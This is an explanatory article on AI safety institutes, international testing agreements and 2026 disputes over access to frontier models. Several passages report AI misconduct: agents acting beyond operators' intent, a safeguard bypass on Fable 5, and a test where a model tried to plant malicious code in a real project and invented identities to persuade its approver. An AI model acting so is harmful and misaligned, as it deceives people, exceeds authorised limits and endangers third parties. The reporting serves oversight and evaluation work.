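# Bilateral and international agreements on AI safety evaluation and institutes

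## AI safety institutes, model evaluations and the first agreements

In bilateral and international agreements on AI safety evaluation, governments agree to test advanced AI models together, share their findings and make their testing methods more alike. The early ones date from 2024, after Britain and the United States had set up public bodies to examine the most capable models and other governments had begun to do the same. They are typically memorandums of understanding (MoUs), written statements of what the parties intend to do that normally have no legal force. A government that signs one formally remains free to legislate on AI. In practice, its freedom may become harder to judge if its testers come to rely on a partner's methods, or on a partner's goodwill for access to the models.

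### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so older models lose the label as newer ones surpass them. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 used a similar definition in their joint declaration, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

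An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from the ExploitBench benchmark. The testers give the model a software vulnerability and count how often it builds a complete working attack. They compare its success rate with those of other models and give a 95% confidence interval for each score, because luck can affect results from a limited number of attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers missed the prompts and tools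 that would bring it out.

A model's behavior is distinct from its capabilities, since it may be able to do something and never do it, or may do it when nobody asked. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's minister for AI, described several cases from that summer in which AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents. A tester can look for this conduct by giving an agent a long task with rules and checking whether it follows them. Safeguard tests examine the protections a developer has built in. Britain's early evaluations included attempts to "jailbreak" models, which means wording a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse.

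Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it. Testing before release matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, a flaw found after release does less lasting damage, but the public is exposed to it until the developer fixes it. Under the US agreements with developers, as CIO Dive describes them, the government evaluates models both before and after release.

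Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. Narayan cited tests in which AISI tracked the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete reliably. From late 2024 onward, that length doubled about every five months, or grew a little more than fivefold a year, and most of the newest models were well above the trend. A reassuring result for one generation of models also doesn't carry over to the next. At the end of November 2026, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

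### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Araujo and colleagues studied the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that they were small technical organizations with a narrow remit, and that almost all their work centered on evaluations. The institutes' research supports these evaluations. The British institute, for example, has explored "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institutes' guidance for industry draws on the same work. The American institute drafted advice on managing misuse, including how to define risk thresholds and guard against model theft. The institutes also cooperate with one another and with the companies that hold the models.

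None of the three institutes had regulatory powers, so they could neither order a company to hand over a model nor block a release. Araujo and colleagues argue that having no enforcement duties spared the institutes much procedure and political friction and let them stay small and expert. They also suggest that being part of government still gave the institutes leverage, since a company that refused voluntary testing might bring compulsory rules on itself. That is plausible, but the leverage lasts only while companies believe that legislation might come. Critics cited in the study also worried that institutes so close to industry might lose their impartiality.

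The European Union's AI Office, launched in early 2024, does much of what an AI safety institute does, but it also regulates the AI market under the AI Act.

Testing arrangements have largely remained voluntary, at least in Washington and London. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-deployment evaluations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. In August the White House finalized a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this framework is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the text.

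Britain's AI Security Institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Westminster is now debating whether the institute can continue without legal powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Ministers promised that same month to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concern the reporting of serious incidents and near misses and the protection of hospitals and utilities, and do not include compulsory access to models.

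### Why governments cooperate

Expertise in AI safety is scarce, and agreements give countries access to the findings of specialists they could not hire themselves. By 2024 Britain had put around £100 million and dozens of researchers into its institute, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations. Araujo and colleagues expected Canada and the EU to be in a similar position.

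The companies are also concentrated in two countries. When Britain and the United States signed their memorandum in April 2024, TIME noted that almost all leading AI companies were based in the US. Most of the rest are Chinese. AISI found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers in other countries have to ask foreign companies for early access or wait for the release. Britain's position looked fragile in 2026, when the US government asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, though it reportedly reversed the request.

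Differences between institutes' tests also create extra work for developers. Suppose a company is about to launch a model in two countries, and both institutes want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. One institute uses short expert questions and the other uses long laboratory-planning tasks. The company's engineers must arrange secure access twice and answer two sets of queries. If the scores differ, somebody has to work out whether the model or the method explains the difference. All of this happens in the last weeks before launch. In April 2024, the British and American institutes planned to use the same methods and underlying infrastructure.

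### From Bletchley to Seoul

The institutional model came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British and American institutes were established a day apart, around the time of the summit, and Japan founded its own in February 2024.

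Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told TIME in April 2024 that she saw Britain and the United States as the driving force behind "what will become a network of institutes eventually". At the second summit, in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to work toward such a network, and NIST announced the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Around the same time, the British and American institutes tested a model together before its release.

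Donelan did not want a law to accompany these measures, saying it would be wrong to "rush to legislate". Her Labour counterpart, Peter Kyle, disagreed and repeatedly promised laws that would require companies to share their safety test results with the government.

### New names

After Labour won the July 2024 election, Kyle replaced Donelan. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.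 The record mostly supports them, since cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and autonomous action already dominated the British evaluations that Araujo and colleagues listed in 2024. The additions were a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the defense and national security agencies. A government statement ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, gave the institute a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from" and promised to share the research with allies.

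The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI keeps voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It must also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore tests models alongside foreign partners while under instructions to resist some of the laws those partners might pass.

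In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a sign of a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's language supports that interpretation, as do the priorities NIST (2026) listed for the center in March, which include the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The tests support it less well because they still cover hazards that the governments at Bletchley had singled out.

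By 28 October 2026, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) shows. The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The company agreements of May 2026 and the Kimi K3 assessment use the older name, CAISI.

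### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain announces its Foundation Model Taskforce |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; Britain and the United States announce their institutes |
| February 2024 | Japan founds its institute |
| April 2024 | Britain and the United States sign a memorandum on AI safety testing |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| November 2024 | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first meets, in San Francisco |
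| February 2025 | Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| December 2025 | The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| During 2026 | The US government asks companies to withhold new models from AISI, and reportedly reverses the request |
| May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
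| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | The White House finalizes its voluntary testing framework |
| 12 October 2026 | The Cabinet Office confirms that AISI is evaluating the latest generation of models |
| By 28 October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| 30 November 2026 | Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, as The Straits Times reports |

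## What bilateral agreements commit governments to

Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the UK–US memorandum on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, lists five things the two institutes "intend" to do: develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one model together, carry out technical research, explore staff exchanges and share information. The summary gives a number only for the joint test and sets no dates. Anyone judging whether the governments kept their word must first decide what each promise would require.

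### The UK–US memorandum, clause by clause

The shared approach covers the "methodologies, infrastructures and processes" behind evaluations. In practice, these are the choice of tasks and scoring, the software that runs the tests, and the arrangements for who receives a model and when. The institutes would fully keep this promise if each could rely on the other's results without repeating the work. Two weeks after the signing, they were already aligning their scientific approaches, according to Donelan's statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

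They have since made partial progress. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. AISI and CAISI both signed the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026. That month the Network, to which both countries belong, completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). There is less evidence of a common process. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, although two institutes with a shared process could have reviewed the models at the same time.

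The promise to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" is the easiest to check, and the institutes seem to have kept it. They tested a model together in late 2024, before its release, and worked together again on Kimi K3. The first test doesn't count on a strict reading because the model was not yet public, but it would be odd to hold this against them, since an unreleased model is harder to obtain and more useful to test. The wording did not commit either side to a second test.

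The research clause has two purposes. The first is to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models. A single jointly written study would satisfy it, so the Kimi K3 assessment arguably does. The second is "sociotechnical policy alignment", which presumably means bringing the two countries' policies on AI and its effects on society closer together. Success here is hard to judge. In the technology deal they signed in September 2025, the two governments agreed on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which is a form of policy alignment but probably not what the safety memorandum's negotiators intended.

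The institutes promised to "explore personnel exchanges", which they could do just by discussing them. The subheading of the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* implied that the exchanges were settled, but the text below it referred only to "exploring" them. The 2025 technology deal, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, includes "exchanging talent between the Institutes" among its aims. That could describe an existing practice or one that had yet to begin. A published count of staff on exchange would show which.

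The information clause is the broadest, since it extends "across the breadth of their activities", but it also has the widest exception. The institutes share information in accordance with national laws and contracts, and both test models under agreements with developers. If a developer's contract bars an institute from sharing its results, the institute can withhold them without breaking its commitment to its partner. Outsiders can infer that the institutes share some information, because they couldn't write a joint assessment otherwise, but can't see what either institute withholds.

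Beyond these five activities, the two governments "remain committed" to developing similar partnerships with other countries. Britain has since made agreements with Canada, Singapore, Australia and Norway, and the United States with Japan and South Korea, although the American agreements came under a new administration with different aims. The governments also "intend" to work with others on international standards for safety testing, but Donelan told Parliament that the institutes "will" do so.

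Businesses wanted more on standards than the memorandum offered. Sarah Cameron of the law firm Pinsent Masons called it "a very positive next step", but noted it covered only the most advanced models. Companies building or using other models still faced requirements that could conflict between countries. She thought joint work by Britain, the United States and the EU would help them more than bilateral deals.

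### Canada: from "will" to "exploring"

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on 20 May 2024, seven weeks after the UK–US signing. Canada did not found its own institute until November 2024 (Government of Canada, 2025). Even so, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) uses firmer language than the American memorandum. The two countries "will put measures in place" to facilitate secondments and share computing resources. AISI "will share" its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility, with the Canadian institute for joint research. The governments "will" also regularly exchange information on standards, but they only "intend" to work with the American institute on "systemic AI safety", the protection of the social systems into which AI is being introduced.

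These verbs differ in how easily anyone can tell whether a government did what it said. "Will share" describes an action, so someone can later check whether AISI shared its computing allocation. "Intend" describes a plan, which a government can drop without having said anything untrue. "Explore" is weaker still, since a single meeting satisfies it even if the meeting ends in a refusal. Breaking a "will" commitment is more embarrassing than abandoning an intention, but none of these verbs creates a legal duty. The Australia–Canada memorandum of 2026, for example, uses "will" repeatedly and also states that it creates no legally binding obligations.

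The strength of a commitment also depends on what governments promise to do. Britain and Canada "will commit to creating pathways for the sharing of expertise", but "pathways" is vague enough that a mailing list might qualify.

A loose agreement can lead to more cooperation than its text requires. In 2025 Canada pledged $1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliable, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The 2024 agreement had not mentioned any such payment.

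The two governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work. The countries will collaborate on "interoperable" standards, meaning standards compatible enough for a company to work with both, with the stated purpose of enabling "recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices. If recognition comes to mean one country accepting checks carried out under the other's standards, this could matter more to companies than anything in the 2024 text.

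They will improve their information-sharing arrangements and use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. A finding that a new model can break into a particular kind of industrial control system, for example, would be dangerous to send by ordinary means. The Five Eyes already have secure ways to send such material and rules on who may read it, so AI testers don't have to negotiate their own.

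On technical work, the governments plan regular exchanges about model capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They are also "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". Coordinated evaluations are new in the 2026 renewal, but the commitment to staff exchanges is weaker than in 2024, when the countries said they would "put measures in place" to facilitate them. The renewal leaves out shared computing and does not mention the memorandum on AI safety that the governments said in 2024 they would work toward. It builds instead on the original partnership and a wider growth and innovation agreement from 2025.

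### Agreements between other governments

The table gives examples of agreements that name institutes or evaluations. "Not published" means that the official summary or press release omits the term.

| Parties | Date | Signatories | Testing commitment | Confidentiality | Duration | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US | 1 April 2024 | Donelan, Raimondo | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Sharing subject to laws and contracts | Not published | Summary |
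| UK–Canada | 20 May 2024 | Confirmed by Donelan and Champagne | Share expertise to support testing | Not published | Not published | Government notice |
| Singapore–UK | 6 November 2024 | Teo, Kyle | Develop testing frameworks together | Not published | Not published | Press release |
| Singapore–EU | 20 November 2024 | Leong, Viola | Joint tests of general-purpose models | Not published | Not published | Press release |
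| US–UK technology deal | 18 September 2025 | The two governments | Work toward best practice in measurement | None | Open-ended; 180 days' notice unless agreed otherwise | Full |
| US–Japan technology deal | 28 October 2025 | Kratsios, Onoda | Work toward best practice in measurement | None | Open-ended; 180 days' notice unless agreed otherwise | Full |
| Australia–Canada | Published 5 March 2026 | Wilson, Chhabra | May develop testing tools and methods together | Confidential by default; nothing classified | Open-ended; six months' notice | Full |
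| Australia–UK | 25 May 2026 | Charlton, Narayan | Share best practice on testing | Not published | Not published | Overview |
| Canada–South Korea | Announced 8 July 2026 | The two institutes | Exchange information on evaluations; explore joint tools | Not published | Not published | Press release |
| UK–Canada renewal | 13 October 2026 | None named | Explore coordinated evaluations | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Not published | Announcement |
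| UK–Norway | 12 November 2026 | Narayan, Micaelsen | Explore sharing best practice on testing | None | None set | Full |

Singapore's arrangement with the EU's AI Office goes furthest on testing. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists shared tools and benchmarks, and joint assessments of the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose models. Singapore had signed a memorandum with Britain two weeks earlier. The ministry's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) refers to developing testing frameworks together but does not specify whether the two institutes would ever run them on the same model.

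When South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, the country planned memorandums with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. South Korea and Canada did not sign theirs until 2026. In Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), the Korean director describes the institute as a sherpa rather than a regulator, and the memorandum's terms fit that modest role. The institutes will exchange information, consult regularly and "explore opportunities" to develop testing tools.

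Australia signed AI safety agreements with Canada and Britain while it was still setting up its own institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists what Australia and Britain "aim to" do, including joint research on how to measure and test risks. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges. Australia, Canada and India also signed a broader technology memorandum on 10 July 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *Australia, Canada and India signed memorandum of understanding* (2026) classifies under design and testing standards.

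The 2025 US agreements made the institutes part of broad technology deals. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) refers to "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's institute. The new focus is metrology, the science of measurement, and industry standards, to promote innovation and continued adoption of AI. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents the change alongside coordinated AI exports. Neither the Japanese deal nor the British one includes a joint test, so both are weaker on evaluation than the April 2024 memorandum.

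Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also signed the Korean deal, with South Korea's science minister, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'*. Speaking in Japan, he said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and offered bilateral agreements as the alternative, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the newest text in the table and among the most cautious, committing the two governments to very little. Ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas". AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share best practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do.

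### What the texts leave out

The Australia–Canada memorandum is much more detailed than the others, though it creates no legal obligations. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) gives each side 30 days from the last signature to name the officials in charge, and gives the two sides 180 days to write a joint workplan. Even counting from the day of publication, the workplan deadline passed at the start of September 2026. The two sides don't have to publish the plan, so a missed deadline might not become public.

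Most other texts lack even these dates. The US–UK technology deal sets deadlines of six months for a ministerial working group and twelve months for a review, but both periods start only when the deal becomes operative, which depends on "substantive progress" in separate trade talks.

The agreements also don't guarantee funding. Australia and Canada each pay their own costs and promise no extra spending. The American agreements with Britain and Japan don't commit anyone to spend money, and Norway and Britain will cooperate subject to "available resources". An institute that loses its budget can therefore stop joint work without breaking the agreement.

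Confidentiality terms are rare in the published texts. Under their memorandum, Australia and Canada expect each other to keep shared material confidential unless it is already public or the recipient obtained it independently, but national law takes precedence. If a court ordered the Canadian side to release an Australian test result, Canada would "seek to provide reasonable notice" before doing so. The memorandum does not authorize either side to share classified material, which the Five Eyes channels in the UK–Canada renewal could carry.

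None of the full texts gives a government the right to obtain a model from its partner or from a company in its partner's country. This omission had the most visible consequences. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners, according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request concerned companies' models, whereas the published clauses of the 2024 memorandum deal with the institutes' own work, and the White House does not appear to have broken any clause. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, described the reversal as a softer American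 stance on international safety work.

Britain would have had no formal channel for a complaint. Australia and Canada agree to settle disputes by "consultations and amicable resolution" and rule out courts and third parties. The other full texts set out no procedure for disputes, and none of them contains a penalty. A dissatisfied government can give notice and leave, or stay in the agreement and do nothing.

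### Is the looseness a mistake?

Much of the informality of these agreements is deliberate, and one good reason for it is speed. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023 and had a memorandum in effect five months later. A formal treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which would have delayed the institutes' testing.

Loosely worded agreements also stay relevant for longer. Since April 2024, developers have moved from chatbots to agents that work for hours on their own. At the rate Narayan gave Parliament, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete grew almost thirtyfold in the two years from late 2024. A treaty that specified the tests of 2024 would now oblige the institutes to run tests too easy to be very informative. The phrase "a shared approach to model evaluations" still makes sense because it does not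 specify the approach.

Stronger promises about access would also be difficult, because both institutes depend on developers' consent. Neither government could have promised the other a right to access models. Such a right would have to start with domestic legislation.

The argument against loose agreements is that they work best when cooperation is easy. Testers who want to compare methods will do so whether or not their ministers have signed anything. An agreement is useful when one side would rather not cooperate, and in September 2026 the UK–US memorandum contained nothing Britain could invoke. Britain regained its access because the US government changed its mind, and the US could withdraw that access again.

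Governments can also easily announce the same vague promise more than once. Staff exchanges appear in the UK–US memorandum of 2024, the technology deal of 2025, the Australian agreement of May 2026 and the Canadian renewal of October 2026, usually as something to explore or make possible. Each announcement can sound like progress because no earlier text set a measurable target.

On balance, loose agreements suit joint research and the exchange of methods, where both sides gain by taking part and circumstances change quickly. They are poorly suited to promises to give access to models or to warn a partner about a dangerous one, which matter most when keeping them is inconvenient. Some of the weaknesses would be easy to fix without a treaty. For example, Australia and Canada have already agreed to write a workplan by a fixed date, and they could publish it and report each year on which parts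 they had carried out.

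## Who gets access to unreleased models and confidential results

The developer of an unreleased model keeps it on servers it controls and gives AISI or CAISI access under a voluntary agreement, which is separate from any agreement between institutes.

### From the offer to the report

Several decisions lie between a developer's offer and a public report, and someone can say no at each of them.

| Step | What happens | Who can refuse |
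|---|---|---|
| Offer | The developer decides whether to lend a model, and how long before release | The developer; its home government can also ask it to hold the model back, or forbid it to share |
| Terms | The two sides settle which version the testers get and which safeguards the developer will switch off | Either side |
| Testing | The institute runs its tests, sometimes with help from the developer's staff | The institute can stop; the developer can cut off access |
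| Feedback | The institute tells the developer what it found | The developer can decline to fix the problems |
| Sharing | The institute passes results to other institutes | The institute; a contract with the developer or national law may also prevent it |
| Report | The institute publishes some or all of its findings | The institute; the developer may have secured a say in the contract |

An institute gains little by refusing, because it then learns nothing about the model, while a developer can refuse and still launch. The developer's home government has more leverage than either. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models it had already released, and in September the White House asked developers not to give AISI access to new ones.

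### What developers have agreed to

The first American agreements date from 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum under which the US institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart, so British testers could influence American models through these agreements.

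CAISI has since renegotiated both memorandums to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. A spokesperson described the memorandums as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

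Under the May agreements, developers may provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a tester can't easily tell whether it is unable to or has only been trained not to. A criminal may later find a way around the refusal. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure the model's underlying ability.

Giving outside testers a model with its safeguards off carries more risk. In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person who had to approve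 it. That person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The May agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials could presumably check a model's answers against secret information, such as details of weapons design. However, classified results are harder to share with allies.

Evaluators from across the US government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Digital Policy Alert mentions no role for foreign partners, whereas the 2024 announcement named Britain. The omission doesn't prove that the US had excluded British testers. The US and British institutes were working together on Kimi K3 two months later, though testing that Chinese model did not require an American company to share anything unreleased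 with Britain.

AISI announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary".

Voluntary cooperation can still give governments extensive access to unreleased models and confidential information. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations, and internal security information (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). The researchers looked for ways around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response. They could not have done most of this work with only a customer's access to the finished product.

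A company that cooperates with government testers can still face action from other parts of the same government. In March 2026 the US Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a security risk despite the company's partnership with CAISI, as CIO Dive pointed out.

### The 2026 dispute over British access

British access looked secure that spring. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited them to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use them to repair their own systems.

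On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. It also released Fable 5, a version of the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. AISI and the US government had both tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

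The June order rested on export control law, which the Commerce Department had never before applied to an AI model itself. Since 2009, the department had advised that remote use of software on American servers is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order treated remote use as an export. On that reading, the US government can require a license for a British tester to log in to an American model from London. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the order in court. The department often uses this type of private letter, but the breadth of this one was "unprecedented," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

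Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's AI. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU negotiated for weeks for access to Anthropic's Mythos, then lost it within days of receiving an offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

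The department exempted a group of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic promised US government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside their evaluators, and a large amount of computing power. The announcement contained no similar promise to foreign testers. By mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

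AISI was still able to test Mythos 5 in late July. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access first, although comparable American organizations did get access, the Financial Times reported. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. In public the Cabinet Office was more diplomatic, telling ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

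On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

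The White House's wish to secure American systems first is partly reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them yet, and every extra organization with access adds to the risk of a leak. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American systems leaves British ones exposed for longer. Chatham House had objected more broadly in July that restricting foreign institutes and allies weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

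A senior official also told Politico that holding models back was "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with AISI's earlier access, unless the official meant only that the United States gets access first. AISI had worked on Fable 5 in the same weeks as the US government, and less than a month before the official spoke, it had tested the unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

The request helps explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, though Anthropic has never given a reason for it. The most likely reason is pressure from Washington, or the expectation of it. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to Mythos 5.1. The timing also fits the July incident, which AISI had made public on 4 August and after which Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations, but the pause doesn't explain why American organizations got the model.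 The model's sensitivity doesn't explain the decision either, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations and AISI tested it anyway, as Ticong pointed out.

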